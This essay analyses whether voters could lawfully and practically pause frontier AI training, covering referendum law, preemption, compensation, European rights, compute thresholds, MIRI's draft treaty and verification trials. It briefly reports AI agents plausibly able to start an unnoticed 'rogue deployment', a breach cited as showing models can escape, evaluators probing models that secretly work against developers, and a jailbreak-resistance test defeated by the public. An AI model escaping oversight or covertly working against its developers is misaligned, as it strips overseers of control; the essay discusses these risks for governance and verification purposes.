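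A citizens' assembly falls somewhere between an electorate and a group of neighbours. Its 150 residents have no special private stake, but they aren't the whole people. A court would probably treat the assembly like an agency and expect the law to set standards for it, as the specimen clause does by putting the safety conditions on the ballot.

State constitutions add their own limits. Ohio's constitution allows local referendums on legislative acts, which set general rules, but not on administrative acts, which apply existing rules to a particular case. A vote to suspend all training above a threshold would be legislative, while one on whether a particular developer had met the conditions would look administrative.

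Congress might be able to create a national vote by passing a law that would suspend AI development only if voters approved. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a tobacco inspection law that applied to a market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Nobody has tried this with the whole electorate.

Voters also need someone to defend their law in court. After a federal judge struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage, state officials declined to appeal, and the Supreme Court held in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) that the measure's sponsors had no standing to appeal themselves. The specimen clause lets residents sue developers, but it should also appoint someone to represent the state if the attorney general refuses to defend the law.

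### When federal law overrides a state

Federal law can bar states from regulating an entire subject, as the Atomic Energy Act did with radiation safety. In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld this moratorium in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste could become unreliable and expensive, and states had always regulated the cost and reliability of electricity. The justices accepted that explanation without searching for a hidden motive, but said that a moratorium based on safety would have been unlawful.

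No federal statute yet governs the safety of frontier training, so a state can still give safety as its reason for a pause. If Congress reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government, as it did with nuclear safety, the state would need another reason. Concern about electricity bills could justify limiting how many megawatts a data centre draws, but could hardly justify limiting how many operations its chips perform to train one model.

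Another part of the ruling is more encouraging for supporters of a pause. The utilities argued that Congress wanted nuclear power developed, but the Court answered that Congress didn't want this at all costs. A federal licence to train an AI model might therefore not require every state to allow the training within its borders.

Attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, supporters apparently failed to get an override into the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

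President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that only Congress can give the administration this power. EPIC is right that an order alone can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit can have an effect before any judge rules. After xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, the state replaced its AI law with one that EPIC considers weaker.

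GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft bill in Congress that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The override would probably cover a state law suspending AI training. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a three-year override at a December debate.

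The other proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. A suspension is not one of these duties, though a requirement to announce training runs might count as transparency. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. They count 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need.

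### Paying for a stop

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. A rule that destroys nearly all of a property's value can count as a taking, but a temporary stop usually doesn't. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused automatic compensation to landowners who couldn't build near Lake Tahoe for 32 months, but it suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of moratoria longer than a year. A single suspension under the specimen clause lasts exactly twelve months, but repeated renewals would face that scepticism.

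State law separately protects vested rights, which an owner usually gains by getting a permit and relying on it. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), California's supreme court held that a company had no vested right to build on a coastal site because it hadn't yet obtained a building permit when a voter initiative imposed new controls. The company had already spent more than $2 million preparing the site. Prologis already had permits in Trenton, so its claim is much stronger than Avco's. The National Law Review advises data-centre developers to confirm their approval dates and any appeal periods.

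American developers need no permit for frontier training, so they could not base a compensation claim on one if voters suspended it. Licensing could change that, because a company with a charter under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might claim that the government had approved its plans and must compensate it for stopping them. A licensing law should therefore state that a later suspension can interrupt any charter.

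### Freedom of science in Europe

Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint". Governments may still limit this freedom by law if they respect its essence and the limit is proportionate. Judges ask whether the limit has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, is no stricter than necessary and does no more harm than the aim justifies. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

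The text of Germany's Basic Law is stricter. Article 5(3) protects research without listing any permitted limits, so only another constitutional value, such as human life, can justify restricting it. Even so, in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld tight rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields and liability for contaminating neighbours' crops. It accepted that legislators could act while scientists still disagreed about the long-term effects.

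Necessity would be the hardest part of the test for an AI pause to meet, because judges would ask why closely supervised training wouldn't be enough. They would also want some scientific evidence of danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific uncertainty, but said that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified it. The Hugging Face breach gives a government more evidence than it had in 2023, though it is stronger evidence that models can escape than that they could cause human extinction.

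Lawfully halting a technology can still be expensive for a European government. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the country's faster exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, but it required compensation for some of the utilities' losses. The government later agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

European citizens can't order a pause through the EU. A European Citizens' Initiative needs a million signatures, and even then the European Commission only has to consider the request and explain its answer. More than 1.7 million people signed one to end EU funding for research that destroys human embryos, but the Commission declined to propose a law, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2019. The Commission can also refuse to register an initiative that is plainly contrary to EU values, as it did with one in July 2026 (European Commission,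 *Commission concludes eligibility checks for two European citizens’ initiatives*, 2026), though it would be very unlikely to refuse an AI pause initiative on that ground.

A Swiss popular initiative would be much harder to overturn in court. With 100,000 signatures, citizens can put a constitutional amendment to a vote, and it becomes law if most voters and most cantons approve. The amendment must not violate the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture, but an AI pause wouldn't. Swiss courts can't strike down federal statutes, so a developer would have little hope of overturning the law that carried out the pause. Parliament could still weaken the pause when it wrote that law. After voters approved immigration quotas in 2014, parliament passed a law without quotas to avoid breaching an agreement with the EU.

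### The right to science and the duty to protect life

Human rights treaties support arguments both for and against a pause. Article 15 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress, and a patient waiting for a cure could cite it against a pause. In 2020 the UN committee that interprets the covenant accepted precaution against unacceptable harm, but warned that precaution should not prevent beneficial progress. Supporters of a pause could cite other treaties that require states to protect life, including from dangerous private activities.

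The closest analogy to a claim that a government must restrain AI is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a climate change case brought by an association of older Swiss women. The European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life because it had no adequate legal framework for cutting emissions, such as a national carbon budget. The court did not rule separately on the right to life.

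In KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that one country's contribution to climate change is too small to matter. Governments would surely make a similar argument against a national AI pause. However, the court left Switzerland to choose its own measures, and it could rely on broad scientific agreement about climate change. There is no such agreement about AI risk. A similar AI case might win an order to regulate, but would be unlikely to win a pause.

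The judgment also limits what a majority can decide. Swiss voters had rejected a stronger climate law in 2021, and the court said that democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority. By that reasoning, a referendum in favour of superintelligence would not release a European government from its duty to protect the people who voted no.

Such a right would have less support in American law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution generally doesn't require a state to protect people from private violence, so an American who wanted to force a government to act would need something like the state constitutional right in *Held*.

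### The safest form

| Form of the right | Free-speech risk | Risk of federal override | Who can repeal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local vote on data-centre sites | Low | Low | Local voters or the state legislature |
| State statute suspending training | Unsettled | High if Congress takes over AI safety | The state legislature |
| State constitutional amendment suspending training | Unsettled | High if Congress takes over AI safety | State voters |
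| Act of Congress suspending training | Unsettled | None | A later Congress |

Local approval of sites is the legally safest form of the right. The judges in *Bernstein* distinguished building permits from permits to publish because building permits give officials few chances to censor. Under *Eastlake*, voters can decide, and *Pacific Gas and Electric* suggests that a limit based on electricity costs could survive even if the federal government took over AI safety regulation. For limits on training, an act of Congress would be safest, preferably with one threshold for everyone and a fixed end date. In federal court, a state constitutional amendment would be no safer than a state statute.

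The most useful ruling would decide whether a limit on computation regulates conduct or expression. The xAI appeal won't settle that question, because it concerns disclosure. Federal courts don't advise on hypothetical laws, so a legislature or voters would have to pass a limit first. A narrow limit, such as a 30-day suspension after a model escapes, would make the best test.

A developer that won an early ruling against a pause might win an exemption only for itself. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law on AI deepfakes in elections probably violated free speech, but limited the order to the plaintiffs. Under a similar order, other developers would stay bound by the pause until they sued too or a higher court ruled.

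## Whether a public decision could actually stop AI development

Even if every court upheld a pause, developers might evade it or do the same work abroad. For a pause to work, a government has to know what companies are building, set a limit that inspectors can measure, enforce that limit, persuade other countries to keep to it, and have a way to end the pause.

### Knowing what companies are building

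In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Voters knew nothing about this, so they could hardly have called for a stop. The companies had no right to block METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), though they decided which confidential facts METR could disclose.

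Amodei promised broader access in September. Evaluators would stay inside the company, watch training, test finished models, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, while AI evaluators work under an agreement that the company can decline to renew.

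Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI decides what assessors need to see for each evaluation. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

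The evaluator Apollo will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. A public veto would depend more on someone checking the notices that the specimen clause requires for large training runs.

Most laws and proposals use a compute threshold because counting a model's calculations is much simpler than predicting its behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators said their science is far from able to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it was very hard to know whether results held outside test settings.

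### A line that inspectors can measure

A standard rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

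An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 2,900 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds, including two from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
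| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | MIRI draft: training needs approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: training is illegal | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ | The specimen clause | 290,000 |

A site with 290,000 of these chips would draw around 400 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes, and nobody could hide it. But a cluster of 290 would fit in one large room, so inspectors would have to search more places if the threshold were lower.

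Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose voters suspend training above 10²⁷ operations for twelve months. By the end of that year, a model that would have needed 10²⁷ operations might need 3 × 10²⁶ at the slow rate or 2 × 10²⁵ at the fast one, so developers could train it legally before the suspension expired.

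Training after the main run causes another problem. Developers now improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation goes into writing text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the 100-billion-parameter model wrote 100 trillion tokens, it would use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as many as the main run. The specimen clause covers this because it counts the "total computation behind an AI model". But an inspector looking at the chips would see a model writing text, just as it does for customers.

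The clause is less clear about distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. A drafter would have to decide whether the large model's operations count towards the small model's total. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which no training threshold covers.

A compute threshold can stop the largest training runs for a year or two. To keep it working after that, regulators would have to lower it regularly, and each time it would cover more universities and small companies whose work poses no danger.

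### The draft international agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much a lasting stop might require. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could already download in 2025, took about four and five times as many operations, respectively. People could keep using existing models.

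Governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. They would then move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the rate above, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one such cluster poses little danger. But 18 such clusters working together, with chips worth about $9 million, could do it in 100 days. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across separate sites.

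At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The plan is to replace some of this access with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish training from ordinary use. These mechanisms are still at an early stage, and they don't help with chips inspectors haven't found. If a country had a million chips and inspectors found 99.9 per cent of them, the remaining 1,000 could do 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, more than three times the limit.

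The coalition would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI, because better algorithms would otherwise make the threshold ineffective. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Members could impose sanctions on countries that broke the rules and, if that failed, disrupt the work by other means. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, acknowledges that this might include military force in extreme cases.

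Dean Ball's fear that a ban would concentrate power applies strongly to this plan. MIRI concedes that officials could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. A companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, adds that governments already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The comparison is fair for limits on chips but less convincing for limits on research, since officials would have to monitor what scientists were working on. American courts would also be far more suspicious of a law against developing certain ideas than of a cap on computation.

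Some might think MIRI's draft agreement is too weak because it leaves the chips in existence, so a country that abandoned the agreement could restart AI development quickly. MIRI admits that destroying the chips and dismantling their supply chain might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but considers its version a better balance between safety and what governments might accept.

### If one country votes to stop

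A vote binds only the people and companies subject to the resulting law, so if the United States suspended training, Chinese developers could continue. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, which is before a twelve-month suspension would end.

Opponents of a pause by the United States alone argue that it could give China a military and economic advantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Opponents also argue that a pause might not reduce the danger, because a less careful developer could build the same system a little later, and that American voters would lose influence, since they can restrain OpenAI but have no power over DeepSeek.

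This objection partly assumes that Chinese developers could overtake American ones as easily as they catch up. That is doubtful, because developers who are catching up can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work. And if the main danger is losing control of AI, an American lead doesn't protect Americans, because an American developer could be the one that loses control. A pause by the leading country would delay the most dangerous systems by roughly the length of its lead. That lead is only a matter of months, so the objection is right that a national veto alone couldn't provide the years of delay that many advocates want.

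Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a self-interested state would prefer to stop. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, runs the institute behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing gives a state a head start, but if that state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*.

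A state prefers to keep a shared pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − *e*^−*B*)/*r* − 1,

and it prefers to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ (1 − *r*)*W*(1 − *P*)(*e*^*B* − 1)/*r* − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *r* is the risk from racing, and *B* measures the head start. The model sets *B* at *r* divided by a measure of technological uncertainty, which is 0.1 in the first row below. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

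| Assumptions | *C* needed to keep a shared pause | *C* needed to pause alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rivals; winner takes all (*W* = 1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Technological uncertainty twice as high | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winning matters less (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state has a 73% chance of winning | Leader 0.4; follower 2.8 | Leader 4.3; follower 13.4 |

Between the two values in the first row, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, as in the stag hunt. A state that considers human extinction more than 8.9 times as bad as winning the race is good should pause whatever the other does.

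The 15 per cent assumption matters more than is clear from the table. Because the model ties the head start to the risk, a state that takes a tiny risk gains only a tiny advantage. But a government might believe it can gain the full head start at very little risk. If I keep the head start from the first row but lower the risk to 1 per cent, a shared pause requires a *C* of about 38, rising to nearly 3,900 at Ball's figure of 0.01 per cent.

 

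In the model, the leader also finds a shared pause more attractive than the follower does, because the leader will probably win anyway. Yet President Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he thinks the risk is far below 15 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They acknowledge that their model leaves out repeated moves, additional countries and domestic politics. It also leaves out verification, so it can show that two states would want a pause but not that either could trust the other to keep it.

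Beijing's position leaves more room for an agreement than Washington's. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times' complaint that Amodei wanted to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". MIRI's draft would address that complaint by giving China an equal seat on the council. But under the draft, the United States would also have to give up its lead in AI, which Amodei wants to protect and Trump wants to extend. The two countries' incident hotline is a much smaller commitment, but officials could use it to discuss larger ones.

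### Where citizens cannot vote freely

Chinese citizens can't vote their government out or vote on whether an AI training run goes ahead. An international pause would therefore depend on public consent in some countries and on a government's promise in others. Arms-control treaties have worked this way before. Soviet citizens, for example, never voted on nuclear inspections. If China signed a pause agreement, it could protect people in China from a dangerous AI system, but it wouldn't give them a democratic right to pause AI development. The same is true of people in democracies outside the council, such as India, if the US and China set the limits between them.

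The difference between the American and Chinese political systems also affects trust. American voters could end a pause at the next election, and Beijing would have warning, whereas the Chinese government could abandon one in secret. Interviews and whistleblowers would be less useful in China, where a researcher who told foreign inspectors about a secret programme would risk prison. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without relying on anyone's freedom to speak, so an agreement with an authoritarian government should depend mainly on physical evidence.

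American voters could still have a direct role if a law required a national vote before the United States joined, renewed or left an international agreement. Such a law would make the American commitment more democratic and harder for a president to drop, but it might also make other governments hesitate to sign.

### How the option could disappear

A right to stop AI is useful only while stopping it is possible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He rates companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but better algorithms and the creation of what he calls a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The public might therefore win the political argument for stopping AI only after stopping it had become technically impossible.

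In 100 days, a cluster of 16 H100 chips can do about 5.5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,800 of 10²⁶. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then in just under seven years the same cluster could, in 100 days, train a model equivalent to one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. If they improve sixtyfold each year, it could do so in less than two years. A government would then have to monitor equipment that many small firms could afford.

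Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a developer could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that to a rival government.

His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to build a harmful successor. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, some existing models may already be close to meeting this definition, and a suspension of training alone would leave them running.

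Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which makes his warning hard to test because people could repeat it every year. He answers that governments can keep the option open at relatively low cost. They could put location trackers in new chips, keep chip production in a few countries, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and encourage small buyers to rent chips from large cloud providers. Renting would make small companies more dependent on the technology giants, a drawback he doesn't weigh.

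Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the combination of legal, technical and institutional means for halting AI development an "Off Switch". They favour an eventual halt, but argue that people who don't should still want the ability to impose one. Supporters of a public veto have particular reason to agree, because without such preparation voters could approve a suspension and then wait years before anyone could confirm that development had stopped.

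### How an international limit would end

The American bills let Congress or a federal department decide when a stop ends, but an international limit needs ending conditions that rival governments can accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, germ warfare, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has succeeded, though most cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

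Finke grades possible conditions on how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily governments can verify them, and how much freedom they leave each country.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
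| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

An accurate condition for lifting a limit on AI development is hard to write. A government could require a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without anyone defeating it on all ten test cases. When its developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that relied on the first result would have lifted the limit too soon.

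The incident condition has the opposite problem, because a strict version might never be met. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. Anyone who wanted the limit to continue could also cause an incident deliberately.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This plan avoids having to define safety at the start, but it favours countries that want to resume development, because any one of them could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to lapse.

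A country could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. Four months would also be long enough to hold the 90-day ballot in the specimen clause. Without that ballot, a president might withdraw the country unilaterally, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress.

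### Tests that could settle the matter

Governments could learn much more about whether a pause is feasible before anyone votes on one. The most useful experiment would be a verification trial between rival states. The United States and China could each let the other's inspectors monitor one of its data centres. The hosts would mostly run permitted work, but would start forbidden training runs at random times and try to disguise them. If the inspectors caught 59 out of 59 hidden runs, they could be 95 per cent confident of catching at least 95 per cent of similar ones. They would also have to avoid raising false alarms during permitted work.

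The same trial should test whether inspections leak secrets. Each host could store a worthless model on its chips and challenge the visiting engineers to steal it. If they succeeded, neither government would let inspectors near a real model. Washington and Moscow set some precedent when they accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

A chip census would test whether governments can find the hardware. Officials could compare manufacturers' sales records with what inspectors count in data centres, starting in one country. A few hundred missing chips would hardly matter for a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but they would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

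A government could test how long a limit on training computation stays effective by giving a strong research team a year to match the best model trained at the limit, using a tenth of the computation. If the team succeeded, legislators would know that they had to lower the limit by at least a factor of ten a year or restrict research as well.

Regulators could hold a drill in which they order one developer, without warning, to suspend a large training run. They would then measure how long outside evaluators took to confirm that the run had stopped and had not been moved elsewhere. Confirmation within days would make a twelve-month domestic suspension practical. If confirmation took six months, half the suspension would be over before voters knew whether the company had obeyed.
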